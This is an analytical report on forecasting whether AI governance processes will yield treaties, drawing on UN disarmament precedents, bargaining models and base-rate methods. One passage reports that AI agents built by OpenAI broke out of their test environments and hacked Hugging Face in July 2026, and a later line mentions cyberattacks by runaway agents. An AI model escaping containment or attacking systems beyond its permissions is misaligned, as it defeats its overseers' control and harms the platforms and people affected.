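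The Conference applies the consensus rule to procedure as well as substance, so any member can stop a negotiation before it begins. It must also decide each year whether to re-establish its committees. In 1994 it had four, on a nuclear test ban, openness about armaments, outer space and security guarantees. Only the test ban committee had a negotiating mandate, and the Conference failed to re-establish the other three in 1995 and 1996. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) reports that observers blamed "linkage", in which some delegations would accept one committee only if others accepted another. The Conference has not negotiated a treaty since 1996, although it held 29 formal plenary meetings in 2025.

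Some bodies keep to consensus even when their rules allow a vote. The conferences that review the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can decide by a two-thirds majority after a 48-hour delay, but have never done so, because most parties think that an outcome without consensus would be politically weak. The reviews of 2015, 2022 and May 2026 all ended without an agreed outcome, according to UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026). A forecaster should therefore check how a body has behaved as well as what its rules allow.

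### Why unanimity slows bargaining

*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) studies why requiring everyone's agreement causes delay. In its model, three or more players must divide a fixed sum. At the start of each round, every player announces the smallest share it will accept. The announcement binds the player with a fixed probability. Otherwise the player finds a loophole and can accept less. For example, a government might promise voters that it will never accept certain terms, then use new information as an excuse to back down.

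A randomly chosen player proposes how to divide a sum, and everyone votes. If too few accept, the players start another round, and the delay makes the sum worth less to all of them.

Under unanimity, the model always has an equilibrium with delay, meaning a pattern of behaviour that no player can gain by abandoning alone. Every player demands as much as possible and bets that all the others will find loopholes. A deal is possible only if at most one player is still bound. With n players, each bound with probability ρ, the chance of a deal in any round is:

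(1 − ρ)ⁿ + nρ(1 − ρ)ⁿ⁻¹

The table shows this formula's results when announcements bind half the time and each extra round reduces the remaining value by 10%.

| Players | Chance of a deal in each round | Average number of rounds | Value lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 2 | 9% |
| 5 | 19% | 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 1% | 93 | 90% |

Miettinen and Vanberg find that the delay disappears under any rule short of unanimity. Even if a deal needs the agreement of all players but one, the proposer can leave out whoever demands the most, so players lower their demands to avoid exclusion. In an earlier version of the paper, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (2023), Miettinen and Vanberg conclude that unanimity does the most damage when there are many parties and long gaps between sessions. UN disarmament talks meet both conditions.

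The result depends on the assumption that everyone would gain from an immediate deal and disagrees only about the shares. Pakistan objects that a fissile material treaty could itself leave it worse off, and dividing the gains faster would not answer that objection. A unanimity rule protects a state in this position. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in the 1960s that every voting rule trades this protection against the time and effort needed to reach a decision.

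By contrast, standard models in which players cannot bind themselves predict immediate agreement under any voting rule. If waiting can increase the sum available, majority rule can do worse than unanimity, because a majority may settle too early.

UN consensus is also less demanding than unanimity in the model, since a state can let a treaty pass and then stay out of it. This should make blocking less common. In 1996, India had less reason to let the test ban treaty pass and stay out of it, because the treaty could not enter into force without India's ratification.

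### Taking a blocked text to a vote

Scientists began preparing for a nuclear test ban long before governments negotiated one. From 1976, a group of government experts in Geneva designed and tested a system for exchanging seismic data, which can reveal underground explosions. The Conference on Disarmament adopted a negotiating mandate in January 1994. In December 1995, the General Assembly asked it to finish the treaty in time for states to sign it in September 1996.

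On 20 August 1996 India rejected the draft test-ban treaty as unbalanced and a violation of its sovereignty, according to RFE/RL (1996). India had proposed a test ban as early as 1954, but it wanted this one tied to eliminating nuclear weapons by a fixed date. It also objected to the clause that kept the treaty from entering into force without India's ratification. Its refusal prevented the Conference from sending the treaty to the UN General Assembly.

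Two days later, Australia asked the General Assembly to take up the text directly. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it, according to the United Nations (1996). Russia accepted this route only because it considered the situation exceptional, and Australia agreed that the route should not set a precedent.

An attentive forecaster could have anticipated the move. Before the final block, Craig Cerniello of the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, told the news agency IPS that the nuclear powers could take the draft to the Assembly themselves.

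After the vote, India could no longer block the treaty's adoption, but it could still block its entry into force. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states with nuclear technology have all ratified it, and India has not signed. The United States signed, but its Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. China has signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The Arms Trade Treaty moved to a vote even faster. Experts had first reported on it in 2008. When Iran, North Korea and Syria objected on 28 March 2013, some delegates argued that the treaty's wide support still amounted to consensus, but the conference president ruled that it did not. Five days later the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

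According to the News Tribune, Russia and China abstained, although neither had blocked the text in March, and the United States voted in favour. China joined the treaty in 2020, the United States signed but never ratified it, and Russia has not joined. This fits Ebo and Prizeman's observation that consensus lets other states hide behind the one that objects. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that Russia blocked formal negotiations in the autonomous weapons talks of November 2026, but that EU diplomats said the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules.

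### Starting again in another forum

Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines needed a new negotiation, because the CCW had agreed only to restrict the mines and there was no finished text to put to a vote. In October 1996 Canada hosted a conference in Ottawa and invited governments to return and sign a ban by the end of 1997. Norway convened the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus proved impossible. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea. Other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

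Norway used a similar approach for cluster munitions after the CCW declined to open negotiations on them in November 2006. Governments began the new process in Oslo in February 2007 and adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008, while the CCW was still working on its own, weaker draft. The ban allows its parties to take part in military operations with states that have not joined, which made it easier for US allies to accept.

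The ban on nuclear weapons began with a working group under the General Assembly, which met in 2016 and did not need consensus. It recommended a negotiating conference by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions. The conference met in 2017 and could also decide by vote. On 7 July it adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands voted against because it thought the treaty conflicted with its NATO obligations, had inadequate verification and undermined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. None of the nuclear-armed states took part.

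In the table, the time for the nuclear weapons ban is counted from the failed Non-Proliferation Treaty review of May 2015. That starting point is debatable because the Conference on Disarmament had already been deadlocked for almost two decades.

| Treaty | Block | Adoption | Time between them | Major powers that have not ratified or joined | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | India, 20 August 1996 | 10 September 1996 | 3 weeks | United States, China, India; Russia withdrew its ratification | RFE/RL; United Nations |
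| Arms trade | Iran, North Korea and Syria, 28 March 2013 | 2 April 2013 | 5 days | United States, Russia, India | Ebo and Prizeman |
| Anti-personnel mines | CCW conference ended without a ban, 3 May 1996 | 18 September 1997 | 16 months | United States, Russia, China, India | Treaty text |
| Cluster munitions | CCW conference declined to negotiate, November 2006 | 30 May 2008 | 18 months | United States, Russia, China, India | Treaty text |
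| Nuclear weapons | Review conference failed, 22 May 2015 | 7 July 2017 | 25 months | All nuclear-armed states | Ebo and Prizeman |

The test ban treaty and the Arms Trade Treaty took less than a month because negotiators already had a finished text. The others took 16 to 25 months because supporters had to arrange a conference and negotiate a text.

### Are treaties without the major powers worth having?

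Critics argue that a treaty adopted over the objections of powerful states binds only governments that were already willing to comply. France told the General Assembly in 2017 that the nuclear weapons ban would not lead to any weapons being dismantled and would deepen political divisions. In the 1996 debate on the test ban, a delegate opposed to the draft objected to treaty-making by "procedural manoeuvre". Some governments also worry that a second forum gives states less reason to compromise in the first.

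Supporters reply that a treaty can make a weapon less acceptable even to states that stay out, because using, selling or financing it becomes more politically damaging. They also point out that waiting for every major power lets the least willing one control the outcome.

The mine ban provides some of the best evidence on how treaties affect behaviour. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million, so the treaty changed what at least one army kept. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in which Russian forces laid large numbers of mines, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided they might need mines again, and all five had left the treaty by February 2026.

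The effect on states outside the mine ban is harder to identify. The United States largely stopped using anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War, six years before the treaty, but supplied them to Ukraine in 2024. Similarly, parties to the cluster munitions ban have destroyed all the stocks they declared, while Russia and Ukraine, which never joined, have both used the weapons since 2022.

The test ban is the strongest case for a treaty having an effect beyond its legal force. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty and about ten between its adoption and 2017, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea, which had not signed it. The United States kept its moratorium on testing even after the Senate rejected the treaty, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections. However, that moratorium began in 1992, before the negotiations, and the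 end of the Cold War had already reduced the demand for new warheads. The treaty may still have helped to preserve this restraint. It did not stop India, which had blocked it, from testing in May 1998, 20 months after the vote.

### "A treaty in this forum" or "a treaty anywhere"

A forecaster who asked in July 1996 whether the Conference on Disarmament would adopt a test ban should have answered differently from one who asked whether states would adopt a test ban at all. The two estimates are related as follows:

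chance of a treaty anywhere = chance in this forum + (1 − chance in this forum) × chance elsewhere if this forum fails

Suppose a consensus body has a 10% chance of producing a treaty, and supporters would have a 30% chance of getting one elsewhere if it failed. The overall chance of a treaty is then 10% + 90% × 30% = 37%, almost four times the chance in the consensus body alone. The difference is smaller when the deadline is short, because supporters who lacked a finished text have needed well over a year to produce a treaty elsewhere.

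The chance of getting a treaty outside the consensus forum depends partly on whether it would be useful without the objectors. A country that joins the mine ban can clear its own land whatever Russia does. A ban on producing fissile material would achieve much less without Pakistan, and its supporters have not left the consensus forum to negotiate a separate treaty. Ebo and Prizeman similarly suggest that flexible voting rules could work for some humanitarian rules on warfare, but that limits on possessing nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that have them. However, supporters of the nuclear weapons ban went ahead without any of those states, mainly to stigmatise the weapons.

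Whether a treaty will bind the major powers needs a separate forecast, and negotiating by consensus has sometimes been more successful at binding them. The Conference on Disarmament agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention by consensus in 1992, and all five permanent members of the Security Council have joined it.

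## Which AI governance processes have been launched, and what did similar bodies lead to?

The UN has two standing processes on AI in general, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue, and neither has a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The General Assembly has also begun discussing military AI. Governments also hold AI summits, which end in voluntary declarations. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, gave negotiators a mandate to write a treaty, and adopted the resulting convention in 2024.

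Similar bodies have mixed records. States adopted a climate treaty less than four years after the UN's climate science panel first met, but the General Assembly had asked the panel to recommend elements for a possible convention. The Internet Governance Forum, the closest model for the AI dialogue, has met since 2006 and has not led to a treaty.

### The scientific panel

In September 2024 the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended a scientific panel, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. The body also considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage. The same month, governments promised a panel and a dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy.

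The UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the founding resolution for both the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution does not contain the words "treaty", "instrument" or "negotiate". The Assembly told the panel to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and the panel may also write briefs on particular themes. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation.

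Governments no longer all agreed by February 2026, when the UN General Assembly appointed the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel first met in person in Madrid in April.

In its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also said that governments need evidence to regulate well, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

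The panel can publish quickly when something goes wrong. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel had published a brief on the incident by the time the General Assembly opened in September, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

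### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Assembly created the Dialogue as a "platform to discuss" cooperation on AI. It meets once a year for up to two days, alongside other UN events. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners take part, and two co-chairs write a summary of each session.

The first session, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from a civil society project on digital policy. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw governments converging on four points, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office, sets out:

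- AI holds promise for development but also carries risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit.
- AI must respect human rights, and children need particular protection.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four points commits a government to any specific action or concerns limits on the most capable systems. The co-chairs also wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

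Child protection stood out as a theme, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). It may also be the easiest subject to turn into binding rules. Governments could add a protocol on AI and children to the 1989 child rights convention, and human rights working groups with a mandate to draft a protocol have usually finished one.

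The second session will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, with the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Unlike their predecessors, they are required by the founding resolution to hold consultations between governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". These will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

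Agreeing on priority areas falls far short of drafting a treaty. The Dialogue's co-chairs have no legal text to work towards, unlike the arms trade working group or the CCW's experts on autonomous weapons. The resolution also does not specify how governments will reach agreement. If they decide by consensus, as is usual, one government could block the common understandings or insist on wording as general as the four points from Geneva.

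The September 2027 review is still the most obvious occasion for a change of mandate, because governments will already be deciding the future of both bodies. But the Assembly could give a negotiating mandate at any time, as it did on cybercrime while an expert group was still studying the subject.

### Military AI and the summits

The panel and the Dialogue may deal only with non-military AI. The General Assembly handles military uses separately, and the CCW's experts handle autonomous weapons. In late 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea proposed a resolution on AI in the military domain, and the First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and 6 abstentions. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. A year later the Assembly called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026.

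The arms trade process also began with the Secretary-General collecting governments' views, after a resolution of December 2006. But those views were specifically on a "legally binding instrument", while the military AI resolution called for views on opportunities and challenges, so the large majority for the AI resolution is weak evidence of support for a treaty. In 2025, the United States and Russia both voted against an Assembly resolution on a narrower and more sensitive question, the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

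Outside the UN, governments have held summits on military AI since 2023. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present supported the declaration, but the United States and China did not.

The better-known AI summits took place in Britain in 2023, South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in February 2026. Each host sets the agenda, and no permanent body has a mandate to follow up. Both the United States and China signed the declaration from the British summit, but the United States and Britain declined to sign the one from the French summit.

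White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States still joined the summit's voluntary declaration, so signing such a declaration is weak evidence that a government would accept binding rules.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe went from expert study to a treaty on AI in four and a half years. A committee of government experts first met in November 2019 to examine whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain. It finished a feasibility study in December 2020 and a list of possible elements a year later. A new committee then negotiated the text from April 2022 to March 2024, and the organisation's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024.

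The process counts as a conversion under the definitions used here, but it took place outside the UN, so it does not change the UN rates. It took 54 months from the first expert meeting to adoption, close to the median of 56 for the major UN committees that finished. The negotiation took about 25 months, less than most.

The membership made agreement easier. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, just before the negotiators first met, and China did not take part. The European Union and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, joined the talks, and nearly all of these governments already had similar laws on human rights.

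The convention also requires little of its parties on the most disputed points. They must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention's rules apply in full to public authorities and companies acting for them, but each party may choose other measures for the rest of the private sector, which develops most advanced AI. The United States was among the governments that resisted full coverage of private companies. The convention excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security.

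The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. A year after the signing, no signatory had ratified it. US ratification now looks unlikely, since the Trump administration opposes even much weaker commitments.

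The Council of Europe's AI convention could reduce demand for a UN treaty among European governments or give later negotiators a draft to borrow from. The Council's 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime had similar effects. It gave Western governments a reason to oppose a UN cybercrime treaty for years, and many of the same offences and procedures appeared in the UN treaty that followed 23 years later.

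### What earlier bodies led to

The table pairs each AI process with the earlier body whose work was most similar.

| AI process | What it may do | Closest earlier body | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Assess research without prescribing policy | Climate panel (1988) | Treaty, 1992, from a separate committee |
| Global Dialogue | Discuss, and seek common understandings in 2027 | Internet Governance Forum (2006) | No treaty |
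| Military AI discussions | Collect views and hold informal exchanges | Cyber expert groups (2004) | Voluntary norms, no treaty |
| AI summits | Adopt voluntary declarations | Nuclear Security Summits (2010–16) | No new treaty |
| Council of Europe committees | Study, then write a convention | Council of Europe cybercrime committee (1997) | Budapest Convention, 2001 |

The climate panel, the IPCC, is the most encouraging precedent. It first met in November 1988 and finished its first assessment in August 1990. The General Assembly opened treaty negotiations four months later. If the AI panel followed the same timetable from its Madrid meeting, a negotiating mandate would come around May 2028, after the review of the Global Digital Compact.

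However, in December 1988 the General Assembly asked the climate panel to recommend "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate". One of the panel's working groups then listed possible elements of a framework convention, alongside the scientific findings. The AI panel has no such instruction, and its reports must not prescribe policy. UN disarmament studies also led to treaties far more often when the experts' instructions mentioned an agreement.

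Governments also commit themselves more to the IPCC's findings than to the AI panel's. Their delegates approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for governments to dispute the science later. The AI panel's members speak for themselves, so they can publish faster, but governments can more easily ignore findings they dislike.

Comparing the climate case with other scientific panels helps show how unusual it was. The table includes UN panels that advise governments on a continuing basis and leaves out one-off studies.

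| Panel's subject | Set up | Did its task mention a treaty? | Treaty on the subject | Founding decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic radiation | 1955 | No | Partial test ban, 1963 | General Assembly resolution 913 (X) |
| Ozone layer | 1977 | No | Vienna Convention, 1985 | UNEP action plan |
| Climate change | 1988 | Yes | Climate convention, 1992 | General Assembly resolution 43/53 |
| Food security | 2010 | No | None | Committee on World Food Security |
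| Soils | 2013 | No | None, though a 1994 treaty covers drylands | Food and Agriculture Organization |
| Biodiversity | 2012 | No | Already existed, 1992 | Panama City meeting of governments |
| Chemicals and waste | 2025 | No | Several already existed, from 1989 | Punta del Este meeting of governments |
| AI | 2025 | No | None so far | General Assembly resolution 79/325 |

The biodiversity and chemicals panels are not evidence of whether panels lead to treaties, because governments created them in fields that already had treaties. Three of the other five earlier panels (60%) worked on subjects that later got a treaty. The share falls to two of four (50%) without the climate panel, the only one whose task mentioned a convention.

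Even 50% is probably too high for AI, because the list of panels is short and people tend to remember the ones that led to treaties. The panels on radiation and ozone also studied measurable physical harms that crossed borders. Fallout from one country's tests turned up in milk and children's teeth in others, and no state could repair the ozone layer alone. Some AI risks, such as cyberattacks by runaway agents, also cross borders, but there is no agreed way to measure them yet. Yoshua Bengio, the AI panel's co-chair, has asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them.

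It is also hard to say how much the panels contributed to the treaties. The United States proposed the radiation committee in 1955 while resisting calls for a halt to nuclear tests, so setting up a panel can be a way to postpone negotiations. The test ban came eight years later, from talks between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, after the Cuban missile crisis and years of public protest. On ozone, UNEP's governing council had to set up a separate group in 1981 to draft a convention. The resulting 1985 convention required little more than cooperation on research, and the binding limits on chemicals came in the Montreal Protocol two years later.

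The Dialogue resembles the Internet Governance Forum. Both meet once a year and are open to companies and campaigners, and neither adopts rules. When governments created the forum at a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, they specified that it would be a "non-binding process" with no power of oversight. This was a compromise between the United States and governments that wanted an intergovernmental body to take over functions it controlled, such as supervising internet domain names, which the United States refused to allow. In December 2025 the General Assembly made the forum permanent.

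The forest forum's history supports the view that governments sometimes create a discussion body because they can't agree on anything stronger. But discussion bodies can still lead to treaties. In 1999 the General Assembly created an informal consultative process on the oceans, which met for about a week each year and could only suggest issues for the Assembly to consider. In 2004 its participants discussed protecting life on the high seas, and later that year the Assembly set up the working group that eventually recommended a treaty. States adopted it in 2023, 19 years after that discussion.

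Governments have held an annual global forum on migration since 2007, outside the formal UN system, and in 2018 they adopted a global compact that is not legally binding. Of the four annual forums on the internet, forests, oceans and migration, one fed into a treaty and two into political instruments. The oceans and migration talks each took more than a decade to produce a result.

The Dialogue is more likely to produce a political instrument than the Internet Governance Forum was, because its second round must seek an agreed text between governments. However, "common understandings" could also end up as a few paragraphs in the 2027 review.

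The nearest precedent for the AI summits is the series of four Nuclear Security Summits that the United States started in 2010 to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Leaders adopted voluntary commitments, and the series ended in 2016 without a new treaty. But the summits encouraged governments to ratify a 2005 amendment to the convention on protecting nuclear material, which gained enough ratifications to enter into force in May 2016, a month after the last summit. AI summits might similarly help the Council of Europe's AI convention gain parties, but only if their hosts promote it.

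### What governments want

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke in the UN General Assembly's annual debate raised AI, up from five four years earlier, according to *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. This attention makes a mandate easier to propose, but it doesn't show what kind of rules governments would accept.

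**The United States** rejects any global AI rules. At the Security Council meeting, Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. The administration is more open to working with other governments on particular dangers. In June, State Department official Jacob Helberg spoke of "potential benefits" in cooperation on some issues and said that talks with allies about certain security threats were continuing, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The United States has also made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, outside the UN's universal bodies. US agreement is therefore likely to come first on small, practical arrangements between a few countries.

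**China** wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, its ambassador in Vienna said in April, according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026). When the Dialogue opened in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for equal participation and "equal decision-making", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

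Support for the UN as a forum is weaker than support for a treaty. A government can back the UN because each country has one vote there, without wanting binding limits on its own companies. China also proposed its own institution in July 2025, a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai.

**The European Union** has accepted binding rules twice, in its own AI Act of 2024 and in the Council of Europe's convention, but it has been more cautious about process at the UN. Some of its members want to go further. In September 2026 about 20 countries, including Germany and Canada but not the United States, called for a global oversight body for AI (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). A body with inspection powers would probably need a treaty, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did in 1956, so their call is the clearest sign that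 a group of governments might support a negotiating mandate. But the group is small compared with the 98 countries that supported or were open to a binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

**The Group of 77**, the developing countries' group at the UN, has 134 members and usually includes China in its statements. Its main demands on AI have been computing power, data, training and a say in decisions. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on help with AI skills and infrastructure. Developing countries might support safety rules in exchange for such help, much as they linked protected areas to a share of the benefits in the high seas talks, but nobody has yet proposed this deal.

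Executives of leading AI companies have also asked for international rules. At the Security Council meeting, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already bans developing such weapons by any means, so the new part would be checking that states comply. Amodei also proposed systems for evaluation and verification, but the United States rejected verification for the convention in 2001.

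A vote in November 2026 showed that governments are divided even about the UN's role as a host of AI discussions. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42. The draft affirms that the UN should bring countries together to discuss non-military AI for development, and it supports the panel and the Dialogue. It does not call for a treaty.

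The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, called it an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand described their objections as mainly procedural. Developing countries were divided. Cuba favoured a larger role for these countries, and Mexico supported the draft but asked governments to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next session, and Paraguay voted against.

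The same number of states, 79, voted for Russia's proposal to negotiate a cybercrime treaty in 2019, and the treaty passed five years later. The 2019 vote created a negotiating committee, while the 2026 one only endorses discussion. Still, Russia can win a contested vote on technology policy with about two-fifths of the UN's members. A mandate to negotiate an AI treaty could pass in the same way, over US and EU opposition. Those governments would then have to decide whether to join the talks and reshape the text, as they did on cybercrime. The full General Assembly will vote on the AI draft in December.

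## How should a forecaster estimate the chance that a new AI process yields a treaty?

A forecaster can start from the record of past processes and adjust for what is different about AI. This gives about a 4% chance that CCW parties adopt a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by the end of 2028, about a 9% chance that the Global Dialogue leads to a negotiating mandate by the end of 2030, and about a 10% chance that states adopt a general AI treaty negotiated at the UN by the end of 2035.

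These estimates are rough. For the 2035 question, other reasonable choices of past cases give answers from 7% to 51%. Better data may not exist. Guest (2023, *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*) searched for figures on how many proposed agreements states conclude, and was more than 90% confident that nobody had published a good dataset.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Word the question so that two people would agree on whether the answer was yes.
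2. Choose one or more sets of similar past cases.
3. Calculate the rate in each set.
4. Convert the rate to the time allowed.
5. If the process has several stages, multiply their chances.
6. Adjust for known features of the new case, and give a range.

### Wording the question

A forecasting question needs to specify the forum, whether the text must be binding, the date, and whether states must only adopt the text or also sign it, ratify it or bring it into force. Small differences in these terms can change the estimate. In October 2025, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 40% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty before 2035 to control or monitor AI development, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. They gave a 25% chance that both would be party to one, which normally requires ratification too. Only 26 people answered the first question and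 22 the second, so part of the gap may be noise.

The forum that adopts a treaty can matter just as much. The prediction-market question *Will autonomous weapons regulated by international treaty before 2029* resolves yes if the General Assembly, the CCW "or a similarly authoritative multilateral body" adopts a binding treaty. Governments banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions at conferences organised by a few of them, and it is unclear whether such a conference would qualify. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may well take that route, so the ambiguity could decide how the question resolves.

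### Calculating a rate

The simplest estimate is the number of successes, k, divided by the number of cases, n. It works badly for small sets. CCW parties have finished work on two subjects since 2003 without adopting a protocol on either, but the chance of a protocol on the next subject is not zero. A common correction is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in the 18th century:

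estimated chance = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

For the two CCW subjects, the rule gives 1/4, or 25%. It is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and it assumes that the forecaster thought every rate equally likely before seeing any cases. With two real cases and two imaginary ones, this assumption largely determines the answer. With 42 finished disarmament subjects and five treaties, the rule only raises the rate from 12% to 14%.

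### Allowing for time

A rate for "ever" is too high for a question with a deadline. If an event has a steady yearly rate r, the chance that it happens within t years is:

1 − e^(−rt)

At 4% a year, the chance over nine years is 1 − e^(−0.36), or 30%. Multiplying 4% by nine gives 36%, which is too high because it also counts the chance of a second event after the first. Conversely, a chance p over t years implies a yearly rate of −ln(1 − p)/t, which lets a forecaster compare predictions with different deadlines.

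Few treaty negotiations finish in their first years, so the chance of completion is not the same each year. The survival estimate for recent UN mandates was a 62% chance of a treaty within five years. Under a constant rate, that implies a rate of 19% a year and a 44% chance within three years, but none of the eight negotiations behind the estimate finished that quickly. The constant-rate formula better suits the wait for a mandate, which can come in any year. For the negotiation itself, it is better to read the chance directly from the survival estimate.

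### Multiplying stages

As with the disarmament subjects, a forecaster can multiply the chance of a mandate by the chance that a mandate leads to a treaty. The second figure must come only from cases that got a mandate. For the disarmament subjects, using the overall success rate of 5/45 instead of 5/8 would count the difficulty of getting a mandate twice and give 2% rather than 11%.

Guest used the same method for an agreement between the United States and China to regulate the training of advanced AI. Assuming that the public and policymakers in both countries had become seriously alarmed and that campaigners were pushing hard for the agreement, Guest estimated a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted and, if they did, a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. Under those assumptions, the overall chance of serious talks was about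 40%. The 60% and 70% were judgements, but splitting the question lets readers see which part they disagree with.

### Adjusting for known features

A forecaster can also use the record to judge how much a feature should change an estimate. Some states voted against the mandate in one of the 12 UN negotiations that finished and in four of the nine that stalled. The rule of succession gives rates of 2/14 and 5/11, or 14% and 45%. By these estimates, opposition was about 0.31 times as common in the negotiations that finished as in those that stalled.

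To apply this, a forecaster converts the starting chance to odds by dividing the chance of success by the chance of failure. A 62% chance becomes odds of 1.63. Multiplying by 0.31 gives odds of 0.51, or a 34% chance. This is close to the record since 1990, in which six strongly contested mandates produced two treaties.

The same calculation for deadlines gives a factor of 2.75, so a contested mandate with a deadline would have about a 58% chance of yielding a treaty. That is probably too high, because multiplying the factors assumes that the features are unrelated, and governments are more likely to set a deadline when they already expect to agree. With only 21 cases, it is safer to adjust for one feature than for several.

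### A binding CCW protocol by the end of 2028

A forecaster could ask whether CCW parties will adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons by 31 December 2028. Three of the five subjects that CCW experts have finished led to protocols, so the rule of succession gives a chance of 4/7, or 57%. This is far too high, because the parties have not agreed that the new text should be binding. They have adopted no protocol in the 23 years since 2003, and applying the same rule to years gives a 1/25 (4%) chance each year, or 8% over two years.

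Three things have to happen by the deadline, and the record gives a starting point for each:

| Stage | Evidence | Estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on a text | Three of four CCW groups told to write a text produced a protocol, but this one has only 20 meeting days | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| No state blocks a binding form | None of ten weapons issues blocked since 1990 later got its treaty in the same forum | 10% | 3% | 25% |
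| Parties adopt it in 2028 instead of postponing | They adopted the 2003 protocol within a year of the mandate to negotiate | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| All three | | 4% | 1% | 14% |

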